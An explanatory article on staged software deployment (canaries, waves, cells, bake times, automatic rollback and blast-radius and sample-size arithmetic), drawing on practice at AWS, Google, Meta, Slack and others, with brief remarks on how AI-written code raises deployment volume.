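# Staged software deployment and how fast AI-written changes can reach production

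## What is a staged deployment, and why can testing not replace it?

A staged deployment installs a software change on an online service in steps, with a check before each expansion. Search engines, shops, banks and cloud providers run their software on thousands of machines, and large operators mostly avoid updating all of them at once. They install the new version on a few machines, compare those machines with the rest, wait, and expand only while the measurements stay normal. If the change turns out to be bad, it has harmed only the users those machines served. A change's *blast radius* is the share of users or machines it can harm before operators stop it. Staged deployment is also called progressive rollout, phased rollout or ring deployment.

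Staged deployment is older than AI coding tools, and code that an AI produces in minutes normally reaches users by the same steps as code that took a person a week. Published figures about AI code often mix *AI-assisted changes*, which a person made with help from an AI tool, with *AI-written changes*, whose code an AI produced.

### From merge to full rollout

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published a step-by-step account of how a software change reaches production. AWS engineer Clare Liguori wrote it as an article, and a year later AWS (2021) attached a reprint to a filing for the US standards agency NIST.

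Suppose a developer has fixed a bug in one AWS service. A colleague reviews whether the code is correct, whether the tests are sufficient, whether existing alarms cover the change, and whether the team could undo it safely. After approval, the developer *merges* the change, adding it to the main copy of the code that the whole team shares. The merge starts the *pipeline*, an automated sequence that builds, tests and deploys the change, normally without anyone looking at it again.

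The pipeline compiles the code and runs unit tests, which check single pieces of the program using simulations in place of all outside services. It then installs the result in a series of test environments that AWS calls alpha, beta and gamma, where integration tests call the running service as a customer would, with both valid and invalid input. The team makes gamma as similar as it can to *production*, the live system that customers use, with the same configuration and alarms. The pipeline usually releases a change together with others that developers merged at about the same time, and the changes in one release form a *batch*.

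An AWS *Region* is a group of data centres in one part of the world, and an *Availability Zone* is a section of a Region. AWS's *Going faster with continuous delivery* defines a *cell*, which is smaller still, as a completely independent instance of a service. AWS builds all three so that one can fail without the others, and its main aim in any deployment is to avoid harming several Regions, or several zones of one Region, at the same time.

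The batch first goes to one machine in a Region with little traffic. This machine is the *canary*, the small part of a service that gets a change first, and the unchanged rest is the *control*. The name "canary" comes from the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. AWS calls this step "one-box" and typically sends the box no more than a tenth of the requests in its Region or zone. (Its engineers use "canary" to mean an artificial customer request that tests the service around the clock.) *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, treats the process as an experiment in which a change is deployed to part of a service for a limited time and then evaluated against the control.

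The evaluation is automatic. At AWS, alarms track the box's error rate, response times and processor use, and an alarm that fires during a deployment triggers a *rollback*, which returns the machines to the version they ran before the change. Often the rollback is already under way when the engineer on call responds. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, in which every code and configuration change must pass a central checker on its way into production. Each time a deployment is about to widen, the checker compares the updated machines with a matched group of unchanged ones. Most of Meta's production pipelines roll back on a failure, but only on the machines that received the change.

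Some faults take time to appear. For example, a program may leak a little memory with each request and run out only after hours. So even when the canary looks healthy, the pipeline monitors the change for a set period, called the *bake time*, after each stage before deploying it further.

The batch then spreads in *waves*, groups of Regions that receive a change in the same step. AWS's sample pipeline starts with one Region that has few requests, where a fault would hurt the fewest customers. It then updates one busy Region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code. Three Regions follow together, then up to twelve, then all the rest. Inside each Region, the pipeline still updates one zone or cell at a time and typically takes no more than a third of the machines out of service at once to replace them. Updating AWS's 24 Regions (the number when Liguori wrote) one at a time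 would carry the least risk but could take weeks, while deploying in waves takes days.

A failed canary still harms the users it reaches. Google's engineers account for that harm with an *error budget*, the amount of failure a service may have in a period while still meeting its reliability target. A faulty release that goes everywhere can use up the budget quickly, but engineers can learn much the same from a canary that uses only a small part of it.

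### Deploying code and turning on a feature

Code can run on every machine without any user seeing what it does. A *feature flag* is a setting that turns installed code on or off without a new deployment. AWS's *Implement change* recommends deploying software with the feature off and turning it on later, either for a small group, as in a canary, or for everyone. If the feature causes problems, the team can turn it off without removing the code.

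Microsoft combines several such layers. It may send an experimental feature to internal staff first, hide it behind a flag even there, and have the flag reveal only an option that each user can accept or decline. Deployment and release are then entirely separate. The code may have arrived days earlier, but exposure depends on settings and users' choices.

Feature flags do not remove the need for stages. Turning on a flag changes how production behaves, and a bad flag change can do as much damage as bad code. AWS therefore sends flag settings through their own pipeline, with the same waves and automatic rollback as application code. A flag also protects only against faults in the code behind it. If the same batch upgrades a shared library that every request uses, no flag protects users from faults in that library.

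### Lead time and throughput

Two measures describe how fast a pipeline is. *Lead time* is the time from when a change is merged into the main code to when it is running for all users. *Throughput* is the number of changes delivered to production per day. AWS's *Application pipeline*, a reference design for such systems, calls for teams to publish lead time and deployment frequency, the number of deployments in a given period. Deployment frequency is similar to throughput, but it counts batches of changes, and a batch may contain one change or fifty.

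Lead time and throughput can move independently because a pipeline holds many batches at once. At AWS, a new batch enters the first step of the first wave once the previous batch moves on to the next step. If each batch takes four days to pass through the pipeline and a new batch of ten changes enters every six hours, sixteen batches are in progress at once. Every change has a lead time of four days, yet the service receives forty changes a day. If the developers write twice as much and each batch grows to twenty changes, throughput doubles to eighty changes a day while lead time stays at four days.

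Google advises teams to keep releases small, because a rollback undoes the whole release, and a release with few changes is easier to undo. It is also easier to find the faulty change in a small release. AWS avoids making its deployment hours too short for a related reason: changes pile up while the window is closed, so the next deployment is more likely to contain a bad one. AI has made these trade-offs more pressing. In *AI in SRE*, an account of reliability work at Google, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues write that engineering organisations aim to quadruple the number of code changes they generate, and they expect traditional waiting periods and canaries to become bottlenecks.

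### What a test cannot reproduce

Testing harder before the merge and then deploying everywhere at once would avoid the days that stages can take, but it would let more flaws reach every user at the same time. Tests do find faults before any user meets them, and KL and colleagues credit the checks before merging with catching a large fraction of defects. However, Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, holds that new software will always contain new flaws because the real world is "more complex and weirder" than the most ambitious testing programme. Four mechanisms explain much of what testing misses.

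**Test environments differ from production.** Meta runs new versions in a pre-production tier that receives copies of live traffic, but KL and colleagues report that scale, the mix of hardware and the load on other services are hard to reproduce there. Unit tests are even less realistic because they replace other services with simulations, and so check the code against its author's assumptions about those services. After an outage of its calendar service, Google concluded that it had done plenty of testing, but the tests had followed a different path from real use and so gave little idea of how the change would perform.

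Microsoft releases software in stages to groups of users called rings, and its choice of rings shows which problems it expects testing to miss. At one large Microsoft team, internal staff receive a release first and find most of the bugs that affect users. Customers who use a wide range of the product come next, to cover areas "the team doesn't test extensively". Later rings are meant to find problems of scale and problems that appear only in large internal accounts or outside the United States.

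A program's behaviour depends on its code and on the data it has stored, such as caches, sessions, cookies and years of customer records. Artificial requests can run every line of code without reproducing much of that data, so Google describes such tests as having good code coverage but poor state coverage. For example, a function that prints a customer's address might pass tests that run every line, then crash in production on a ten-year-old record created before the form had a country field.

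Some systems are also hard to test realistically because the test would have real effects. Artificial load on a billing system might send requests to credit card companies and charge actual customers, so engineers leave the code that does this untested. Engineers can get realistic requests by copying live traffic to the new version and discarding its answers. But if the new version and the live system share a cache (a store of recent answers), each fills it for the other, and the new version looks faster than it is.

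While a deployment is in progress, some machines run the old code and others the new, and two versions that each work correctly alone can fail together. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of two servers that signal each other every five seconds to show that they are running. A server closes the connection if it receives no signal in that time. A developer then changes the interval from five seconds to ten. This one-number change works in a fleet made up entirely of new servers, but during the deployment the new servers signal too seldom for the old ones, which close the connections. In a large fleet, many connections drop and customers notice.

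AWS has seen changes pass all their tests and then cause errors in production because the tests never ran the old and new versions together. In one case, the test environment had only one server for each service. In another, it had several, but the team updated them all at once to save time. AWS now uses the same deployment settings in testing as in production. It also tests whether the two versions can coexist by updating about half the test fleet, letting both versions run, completing the deployment, and then rolling everything back the same way.

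This mechanism is a problem for staged deployment as well as for testing, because the stages create the mixture of versions and a slow rollout prolongs it. It can also make a rollback fail. If the new version compresses the data it saves and the old version has no code to decompress them, a rollback leaves the old version with files it cannot read. AWS splits such a change into two deployments. To move from one file format to another, a team first deploys code that can read both formats but still writes the old one. After a bake period, usually a few days, it deploys code that writes the new format. Each deployment can be rolled back safely, but the change has to go through the pipeline twice.

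**Some faults appear only at full load.** Google notes that performance defects typically show only under heavy traffic, and gives the example of several processes competing to write to the same database. A canary can miss these too. If a change adds one database query to every request, a canary with 1% of the traffic adds only about 1% of the eventual extra load, which the database can handle. The problem then appears at a wider stage, which is one reason to have several. Deploying at a quiet hour makes such defects even harder to detect. Catchpoint's *SRE Report 2026* (2026), from a company that sells monitoring tools, also describes systems that slow down under load and stay down after the original cause has gone. A rollback may come too late for that kind of fault.

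Unlike testing, a canary comparison can miss a failure that also affects the control. The canary and the control often depend on the same databases and networks. If a bad canary overloads a shared resource, both groups can get worse together and the comparison shows no difference. Google advises checking the canary against fixed reliability targets as well as against the control.

### How many outages begin with a change

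These mechanisms matter because changes often cause outages. Google's handbook says that most of the company's incidents begin with a *binary push*, which installs a newly built program, or a *configuration push*, which installs new settings. The figures come from Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of postmortems, the reports that engineers write after an outage. Between 2010 and 2017, binary pushes triggered 37% of outages and configuration pushes 31%. Changes in user behaviour came next with 9%, and failing hardware accounted for only 2%.

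The table lists the "top eight" triggers and their shares add up to exactly 100%, so Google may have left rarer triggers out of the total. If so, the true share of pushes is somewhat lower. A trigger is also different from a root cause, because a push can set off a weakness that had been in the system for years. In the same analysis, software faults were the root cause of 41% of outages, failures in the development process of 20% and complex system behaviour of 17%.

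*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) still cites Google's figure of "roughly 70%". Newer counts are higher but less well documented. Slack's *Deploy Safety* (October 2025) reports that the workplace messaging company's own changes, most prominently code deployments, triggered 73% of its customer-facing incidents. That count dates from about mid-2023, when Slack began a programme to reduce such incidents. Komodor (2025) reports that nearly eight in ten incidents stem from recent system changes at businesses that use Kubernetes, a common system for running applications across many machines. Komodor sells tools for diagnosing those incidents, and a recent change is easy to blame when changes are constant, so its figure deserves less weight than Google's or Slack's.

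Incidents at AI services may follow a different pattern. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers resolved 8.9% of incidents by rolling back a deployment and 6.3% by rolling back a configuration, about 15% in all. That is far below Google's 68%, but the study counted how incidents were fixed, not what triggered them. Engineers can also fix a bad change without rolling it back, and they resolved another 13% of incidents by correcting or adjusting the configuration. Changes could therefore have triggered well over 15% of the incidents.

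The *change failure rate*, the share of deployments that cause a failure needing a rollback or a fix, is usually small. Kapel and colleagues examined 175,000 changes that the Dutch bank ING deployed between November 2022 and October 2023, and linked about 2.4% of them to a serious incident. They could link a change only if an incident record listed it as the cause, and their earlier work at the bank had found such links hard to establish, so the true share may be higher. ING also counted only incidents in the top two of its five priority levels, so the 2.4% excludes less serious failures that the usual change failure rate would include.

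Even a low rate produces many incidents when there are many changes. ING's 2.4% comes to about 4,000 changes in the year, or eleven a day. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed technology company that receives tens of thousands of changes every day. All of them go through automated tests, code review and canaries, but a small fraction still cause severe incidents. The company used to forbid all changes during its most profitable weeks, such as the holiday season. This reduced risk but delayed developers' work, and the company has since moved towards assessing risk more flexibly.

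There is little evidence on how many of these incidents a canary would stop. In *Canary analysis*, written in 2018 or later, Davidovich, who worked on operations at the Google-owned navigation app Waze, and Chamley, who worked for Google Cloud, report Waze's estimate that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. They give no count of incidents, no period and no method, and the pipeline they describe was still on trial, with a person confirming each canary verdict by hand. The estimate is best read as an experienced team's judgement. If Waze's incidents had the same mix of triggers as Google's, a quarter of all incidents would be a little over a third of those that begin with a change.

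## How do blast-radius limits cap the damage?

Staging a deployment does not make the change less likely to fail. As Brooker points out, it reduces the blast radius when something does go wrong. A simple formula approximates the damage:

*harm = share of traffic exposed × failure rate × time until rollback*

The damage from a faulty deployment depends on the share of all requests that reach the new code, the fraction of those requests that fail because of the fault, and the time from the first failed request until the old version is serving everyone again. The second factor is the failure rate, which differs from the *change failure rate*, a measure of how many deployments are bad. Engineers cannot know the failure rate in advance, but they can limit the share exposed by deploying in small steps and the time by rolling back automatically.

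Google gives the example of a small web service whose new version fails 20% of requests. If engineers send that version 5% of the traffic as a canary, the overall error rate is 20% × 5% = 1%, compared with 20% if they release it everywhere.

The same arithmetic works for an error budget. A service with a monthly target of 99.9% has an error budget of 0.1%. In a 30-day month, that is 43.2 minutes of full outage, or a longer partial failure that adds up to the same amount. Suppose the 20% fault lasts 30 minutes before rollback. Released everywhere, it uses 30 × 20% = 6 minutes, or 14% of the budget. In a 5% canary, it uses 0.3 minutes, less than 1% of the budget.

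The month's budget therefore covers seven such failures if every release goes everywhere at once, and 144 if canaries catch them all. A team with a 2% change failure rate could make about 360 deployments a month in the first case and about 7,200 in the second. Real faults vary, and canaries miss some of them. Still, a team that wants to deploy much more often has to make its failures rarer or smaller.

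Google's engineers point out in a footnote that a team with a small enough canary can run one continuously. If a service normally succeeds on 99.95% of requests and its target is 99.9%, a canary with 0.05% of the traffic could fail every request all month and the service would still meet its target.

Google's calculation assumes that engineers take as long to detect and roll back a fault in a canary as in a full release. A fault may take longer to show in a small canary, which receives fewer requests. Even so, a 5% canary does less harm than a full release unless detection and rollback take more than twenty times as long, which in Google's example means more than ten hours instead of 30 minutes.

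### One box, one zone, one Region

Limits on a deployment's reach follow the boundaries that cloud companies already build to contain failures. Customers who need high reliability run copies of their systems in several Availability Zones and count on the zones failing independently. AWS has a rule against deploying to several zones of a Region at the same time, which it calls critical to that independence.

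Suppose each of two zones is down 0.1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together for 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, or about half a minute a year. If instead a tenth of each zone's downtime comes from bad deployments that always hit both zones at once, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year, a hundred times as long, even though each zone is down no more than before.

AWS deploys a change to more Regions at once as evidence builds up that it is safe, but throughout the rollout it deploys to only one zone or cell at a time within each Region.

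Every wave starts with one box, even when the change has already run in other Regions. A "box" can be a virtual machine, a container, or a small percentage of the calls to a function that AWS runs on demand. A deployment replaces at most 33% of a Region's machines at a time because AWS sizes each service to survive the loss of a whole zone, so the remaining two thirds can handle the load.

The table applies the formula to an imaginary service with five waves. The first Region has 1% of worldwide traffic, the second 10%, the next three together 15%, the next twelve 50%, and the remaining Regions 24%. A fault lies dormant, then starts causing 20% of requests to fail wherever the new code is running. Rollback takes 30 minutes.

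| Where the new code runs when the fault appears | Share of worldwide traffic exposed | Cost in minutes of full outage |
|---|---|---|
| One box in the first Region | 0.1% | 0.006 |
| All of the first Region | 1% | 0.06 |
| After wave 2 (2 Regions) | 11% | 0.66 |
| After wave 3 (5 Regions) | 26% | 1.56 |
| After wave 4 (17 Regions) | 76% | 4.56 |
| Everywhere | 100% | 6 |

Faults that appear within the first wave do almost no damage. After wave 4, most users already have the new code, so the stages offer little protection. The limits therefore cap the damage only for faults that appear early, which is why operators wait longest during the early waves.

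Google Cloud also releases changes in growing waves, and it bans updating locations in different waves at the same time. Its engineers choose the first waves to protect most customers while still exposing the change to varied workloads. These aims conflict because a location with few customers tends to have less varied workloads. To address this, Google Cloud adds artificial workloads that imitate common customer patterns, while AWS makes a busy Region its second wave.

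Microsoft first releases production changes to Azure, its cloud platform, in two *canary Regions* that it keeps partly for this purpose. These are complete Regions with nearly all Azure services. They host some of Microsoft's own services, several from other companies, and a small group of outside customers who have accepted an invitation. Microsoft's engineers also cause failures there on purpose to practise recovery. The first outside customers exposed to a bad change have therefore agreed to early updates, whereas in AWS's pipeline they are the ordinary customers of a quiet Region.

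Azure then moves to a pilot phase, which is still small but includes more varied hardware, such as servers with graphics chips or very large memories. Microsoft's *Validate service updates to avoid disruption to your production API Management instances* names West Central US as the current pilot region. It advises API Management customers to run a less important copy of their system there, so that they see a bad update before it reaches the copy they depend on.

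As the change spreads more widely, Azure updates one Availability Zone at a time within a Region. Microsoft also pairs each Region with another so that customers can store copies of their data in both, and Azure updates one of these *paired Regions* before the other. If a bad update damages storage in the first Region, the second still runs the old version. The two canary Regions are also a pair, which lets engineers test copying data between Regions before the change reaches ordinary customers.

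### Cells

Regions and zones are large. If a third of a service's customers are in one Region, even a deployment to a single zone there may reach a ninth of all customers. Cells let a team divide a service more finely.

AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares cells to the watertight compartments of a ship. Cells share no stored data, and each handles a fixed portion of the requests. A thin *router* in front of the cells assigns each request to a cell using a *partition key*, such as the customer's ID number. A service with ten equal cells keeps 90% of its requests working when one cell fails. A team with 30 machines can split those same machines into cells, though it must add the router.

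Cells and ordinary canaries distribute harm differently. Suppose a fault that breaks 20% of requests reaches 5% of traffic. If the service assigns requests to machines at random, every customer sees about 1% of requests fail, and a retry usually works. If the 5% is a cell, one customer in twenty sees 20% of requests fail and the others see no failures. The formula gives the same harm in both cases, but with a cell the operator knows exactly who is affected, and any bad data stays within the cell.

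Dividing a service into cells also limits the damage from "poison pill" requests, which crash the machine that handles them. A customer's program may repeat such a request and crash one machine after another, but the router keeps sending it to the same cell, so the crashes don't spread to other cells.

Teams can combine these limits. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* suggests using the first cell as a canary and giving each cell a canary of its own. If a Region has 20 equal cells and the first cell's canary takes 10% of that cell's requests, a bad change initially reaches 0.5% of the Region's traffic.

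Dividing a service into cells makes it more complex to run. AWS's *Cell deployment* warns that a team may go from one instance of its service to tens, hundreds or even thousands, and needs an automated pipeline from the start. More cells also mean more deployment steps, so a team that wants to keep its lead time from growing has to update many cells at once in the later waves. All cells still share the router, which is one reason AWS advises making it as thin as possible.

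### Automatic rollback

The time in the formula includes detecting the fault, deciding what to do and restoring the old version, and automation shortens all three. At AWS, each service has an alarm in every Region that pages the engineer on call, and the same alarm typically triggers the rollback. In AWS's sample configuration, any of nine conditions sets off the alarm: too many failed requests, slow responses (measured in three ways), heavy use of processor, memory or disk, errors in the logs, or machines that fail their health checks.

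AWS teams often run several small services that call one another, and a bad change to one may first cause errors in another. So they combine the alarms for all their services, and the results of simulated customer requests, into one aggregate alarm. If any part of it fires in a Region, all the team's ongoing deployments there roll back. This also reverts some harmless changes, but the team doesn't have to identify the faulty one while customers are seeing errors.

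A single box needs its own alarms because its failures may barely change the service-wide error rate. In Google's example, that rate is only 1%, which may look like ordinary noise, but measuring each version separately shows a 20% error rate on the canary. Similarly, if a service-wide alarm fires at 5% errors, a box with a tenth of the traffic could fail 40% of its requests and raise the total by only four percentage points. The alarm would not fire, and the pipeline would deploy the change to the other machines. AWS therefore adds alarms on the same kinds of measurements for the one box alone.

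Google advises measuring a canary over a period no longer than the canary itself. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and its alarm counts errors over the past hour, errors from before the deployment can make a healthy version fail the canary.

An alarm that counts errors from all versions can also block a repair. During an outage, the old version's errors may trigger a rollback of the deployment that fixes them. *When Canary Alerts Go Wrong*, from the feature-flag software company Flagsmith, describes an outage in which the canary process delayed a fix. The next day the company added an option to skip the canary for urgent fixes, and it later limited its canary alarms to the version being deployed. AWS's pipelines don't start a deployment while the team's alarm is firing, but developers can override the block when the deployment is part of the recovery.

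After an alarm fires, a faster rollback limits the damage. Some AWS teams deploy new code to as little as 5% of their machines at a time but roll back 33% at a time. Suppose each group of machines takes ten minutes to replace. After twenty minutes, a deployment in groups of 5% has reached about 10% of the machines, while one in groups of 33% would have reached 66%. If the fault appears only after every machine has the new code, a rollback in groups of 5% would take 200 minutes, while one in groups of 33% would take about 30. Rolling back quickly is less risky than deploying quickly because the old version has already run in production.

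Slack's experience is evidence that the time taken to detect and reverse a bad deployment matters. Its customers regarded interruptions of under about ten minutes as a "blip", so the company set a goal of detecting and reversing bad deployments automatically within ten minutes, before they reached 10% of its machines. The hours of customer impact from serious incidents caused by Slack's own changes peaked between February and April 2024, fell sharply after it introduced automatic rollbacks, and were 90% below the peak by January 2025. Slack was running many other safety projects at the time, and any comparison with a peak exaggerates the gain. But its engineers had already tried automatic alerts with manual rollback, and they saw the large improvement only after they automated the rollback too.

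Automatic rollback works only if engineers trust the alarms. KL and colleagues report that each false alarm at Meta paused or reversed a deployment and lengthened the queue behind it, and that engineers stopped investigating checks that often fired for no reason. Over one year, Meta cut its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, mainly by showing teams how their checks performed, letting them test proposed checks against 30 days of past data, and improving the default checks that most teams never changed. Two senior engineers then classified 500 randomly chosen failures and found that the reported rate was only about half a percentage point too low. Reducing false alarms lets a company with many more changes deploy more of them without weakening any stage.

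### Where the formula breaks down

The formula treats harm as failed requests that stop when the rollback ends. Neither assumption holds when servers share data. If the new version in AWS's compression example saves its files to a store that all servers use, servers running the old code can't read them while the deployment is still in progress, so the harm reaches customers whose requests never touched the canary. If a service saves 1,000 records a second and a 5% canary runs for 30 minutes before an alarm fires, the canary will have written 90,000 records, any of which may be faulty, and a rollback repairs none of them.

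Old code can also do damage. When an old server updates a record, it may erase a field that a new server has just added, unless its programmers designed it to keep fields it does not recognise. Splitting a format change into two deployments reduces these risks. A team can reverse either deployment while it is under way, but it cannot return to the original version after both, because that version cannot read the new format.

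A canary can also harm the control when the two share no database. Google describes a customer who sends two requests in a row, where the canary's response to the first changes what the customer's program sends next. If the second request reaches the control, the control may fail because of the canary's mistake. Exposure is then larger than the canary's share of traffic.

Dependencies between services widen the blast radius in a similar way. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that checks repairs proposed by an AI model before they run on live services. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) defines the blast radius of an action as a sum over every service within a set number of links from the target:

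*blast radius = sum of (traffic weight of the service × probability that the action degrades it)*

Suppose a repair is certain to disturb a payment service with a weight of 0.2, and has a 40% chance of disturbing a checkout service with a weight of 0.5 that depends on it. The blast radius is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, twice the weight of the payment service alone. The probabilities are estimates, and GuardedAct uses the result only to rank an action as low, medium or high risk against 50 past incidents. Meta takes a more direct approach, searching past data for services whose measurements move together. When one of them receives a change, Meta also runs the health checks of that service's critical dependencies.

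Many small canaries can add up to a large exposure. Uber (2024) reported that its main repository of Go code received more than 1,000 changes a day and fed almost 3,000 services. A single change could affect all of them, although most changes touched only a few. Suppose a change to a shared library reaches 100 services at about the same time, each service runs a 1% canary, and one customer request passes through all 100. The chance that the request avoids every canary is 0.99^100, or about 37%. So about 63% of such requests would meet the new code somewhere, although no team has exposed more than 1% of its traffic.

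An average can also hide harm to a few customers. A fault that breaks every request from one large bank may barely change a whole Region's error rate. Google Cloud groups customers with related workloads into cohorts and alerts when one cohort departs from its normal performance, even if overall performance looks normal.

Some harms do not grow in proportion to traffic or time. Google says its model covers availability and leaves out incidents such as data leaks. If a service has ten million users and a 1% canary shows private records to strangers, it may expose 100,000 people within minutes. The monthly error budget would show no loss because every request succeeded, and rolling back the code would not retrieve the records.

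## How long must a canary or a bake period run?

Before each expansion of the rollout, the new code must handle enough requests for rare faults to show up in the error counts and run for enough hours for slow faults to develop. Brooker therefore measures the wait in hours, requests, or both. Sending more traffic to the canary collects requests faster, but it does not make a fault that appears only at midnight appear any sooner.

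### Enough requests

Suppose a canary has handled *n* requests and none has failed. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and requests fail independently, the chance of *n* clean requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

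AWS gives the example of a team that waits for 3,000 good data points and no bad ones before it continues a deployment. If each data point is one request, the team can be 95% confident that the new version fails less than 0.1% of the time. AWS also describes pipelines that wait for at least 100 requests to a particular operation, such as "Create". If all 100 succeed, the team can be 95% confident only that less than 3% of Create requests fail. With a fault that breaks 2% of them, 100 in a row would still succeed about 13% of the time.

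The rule applies only to the kinds of request the canary has received. If Create requests make up 1% of the traffic, 3,000 requests include about 30 of them, and the limit for that operation is 10%, not 0.1%. Google notes that a service whose requests are all alike needs less traffic than one with varied requests. Counting each kind separately helps, but Brooker points out that engineers must then know in advance which requests matter, and that usage changes with the season. For example, a tax service may receive hardly any filing requests in August.

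Requiring a run with no failures also works only for services that almost never fail. Suppose a healthy service fails 0.1% of requests for ordinary reasons, such as dropped connections. Its chance of 3,000 successes in a row is 5%, so the requirement would delay nearly every good release. For such a service, engineers need to compare the canary's error rate with the control's.

### Telling two error rates apart

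A comparison can go wrong by reporting a difference where there is none, or by missing a real one. Engineers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm (the *significance level*) and want an 80% chance of catching a real difference (the *power*). For error rates *p₁* and *p₂*, each group then needs about this many requests:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To tell a 0.2% error rate from 0.1%, the formula gives about 23,500 requests in each group, which would produce about 24 errors in the control and 47 in the canary. With a tenth as many requests, the expected counts would be about two and five, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

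The table shows how long a canary with 1% of the traffic takes to collect its share when the control's error rate is 0.1%.

| Canary's error rate | Requests needed in each group | Service with 1,000 requests per second | Service with 1 request per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,900 | 5 minutes | 3.4 days |
| 0.3% | 7,800 | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 40 minutes | 27 days |
| 0.15% | 78,400 | 2.2 hours | 3 months |

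The number of requests needed depends mostly on the size of the difference the team wants to detect and hardly at all on the size of the service, so small services wait far longer. The team with one request per second could give its canary half the traffic and finish the 0.2% comparison in about 13 hours, but a bad release would then reach half its users. It could also look only for large faults, since a version that fails 20% of requests has a 95% chance of failing at least once in its first 14. If the control handles far more requests than the canary, its error rate is known more precisely and the canary needs fewer requests, perhaps half as many.

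Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* (updated July 2026) describes canaries of 1% of traffic or less that run for a few hours to a day. The company expects a group this small to reveal a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay. It leaves subtler measurements to later stages of 10% and 50%, and warns against drawing conclusions from engagement or retention figures at 1%. KL and colleagues report that in Meta's checking system, the owner of a check can set it to skip the smallest canaries, which provide too little data for a conclusion.

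### Enough hours

Some faults appear only after a new version has run on a machine for long enough, however many requests the canary handles in total. Suppose a server has 16 GB of memory and its program normally uses half. A new version fails to release 400 MB of memory an hour, so the free 8 GB runs out after 20 hours and the program crashes. A canary of ten such servers handles ten times as many requests as a canary of one, but each server still takes 20 hours to fail.

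The usual minimum bake times at AWS are one hour for a one-box stage, 12 hours for the first wave, and two to four hours for every wave after that. Suppose a pipeline used these minimums, with four hours for later waves, and ran around the clock. Ignoring the time the installation itself takes, the leak would spread as follows:

- **Hour 0:** one box in the first Region gets the new version, and the rest of that Region follows at hour 1.
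- **Hour 13:** the first Region's bake time ends without an alarm, and one box in the second wave gets the change. The rest of that wave follows an hour later.
- **Hour 18:** the third wave starts, and by hour 19 five Regions run the new version.
- **Hour 20:** the first box runs out of memory. The other servers in the first Region follow at hour 21.

By then the first Region's bake time is long over, so an alarm will no longer reverse the deployment automatically. An engineer has to connect the crashes with a change made the day before. There is still time to protect the other Regions, because the first box in the second wave will not run out until hour 33, and the rest of that wave until hour 34.

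AWS's actual schedule would probably catch this leak earlier, because its pipelines do not start deployments at night. If the change reached the first box at 10:00, the first Region's bake time would end at 23:00 and the second wave would wait until morning. The first box would crash at 06:00, before any other Region had the change.

Better measurements can also shorten the wait. An alarm set at 90% memory use, the limit in an example from KL and colleagues, would go off on the first box after 16 hours. Comparing the canary with the control would show the canary using 1.6 GB more memory after four hours, well within the 12-hour bake. KL and colleagues prefer comparisons to fixed limits for slow faults in general.

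Frequent deployments can hide a memory leak. If a new batch reaches the same servers every ten hours, each installation restarts the program and frees the leaked memory, so no server reaches hour 20. The crashes begin when deployments pause, for example over a weekend.

Other faults depend on what happens at a particular time:

- **Daily and weekly peaks.** Since many performance faults appear only under heavy load, an hour of watching at 03:00 is weaker evidence than an hour at the busiest time of day. Only a 24-hour wait covers every hour of the day, and only a full week covers both working days and the weekend. Many AWS teams avoid late-afternoon and Friday deployments because some faults take hours to surface, and would then do so when few engineers are at work.
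- **Scheduled jobs.** If a program runs a clean-up job at 02:00 each night, a 12-hour bake that starts at 10:00 ends before the job runs. If the start time were random, the bake would include a nightly job half the time and a monthly job less than 2% of the time. For rare jobs it is more practical to start the job by hand on the canary than to wait for it.
- **Long units of work.** A web request usually finishes within seconds, but encoding a long video may take hours. If encoding takes six hours and the new version fails at the last step, a one-hour canary shows no errors. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes. When the work has several steps, canary machines should handle all the steps of the same unit. Otherwise a control machine may finish a job that the canary started, and the measurements for the two groups mix.

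Engineers cannot list every such fault in advance, which is a reason to wait even after the request count is high enough. AWS reports that, after long internal debates, many of its teams decided to wait a fixed time in addition to collecting good data points, so that people outside the team have a chance to find what the tests missed. The wait ranges from minutes to hours and is longer where a fault would do more harm or take longer to repair.

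No canary or bake period of practical length catches every problem. Brooker cites a long outage at the games platform Roblox, triggered by a design flaw that had lain dormant for a long time. Waiting also delays the other changes queued behind the one under test. A team that deploys 20 times a day and runs one canary at a time, as Google advises, has at most 72 minutes for each.

### Why comparing before and after misleads

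The simplest comparison, which needs no control group, is to replace the whole service and compare its error rate before and after the deployment. Google warns against relying on this, because time is one of the biggest causes of change in the measurements. For example, a service for offices might fail 0.1% of requests at weekends and 0.2% on Mondays, whatever version it runs. A team that deployed on Monday morning would see the error rate double and might reverse a harmless change. If the team deployed a faulty version on Friday evening, the lower weekend error rate could hide the fault.

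Monday affects a canary and a control running at the same time equally, so comparing the two cancels the effect. The comparison also cancels traffic spikes, which would otherwise force engineers to set loose limits. For services that run on only one machine, KL and colleagues fall back on comparing the machine with its own past.

Google concedes that the before/after method may expose a completely broken release sooner, because it replaces everything. But all users suffer in the meantime, and the total time to recover may be no shorter.

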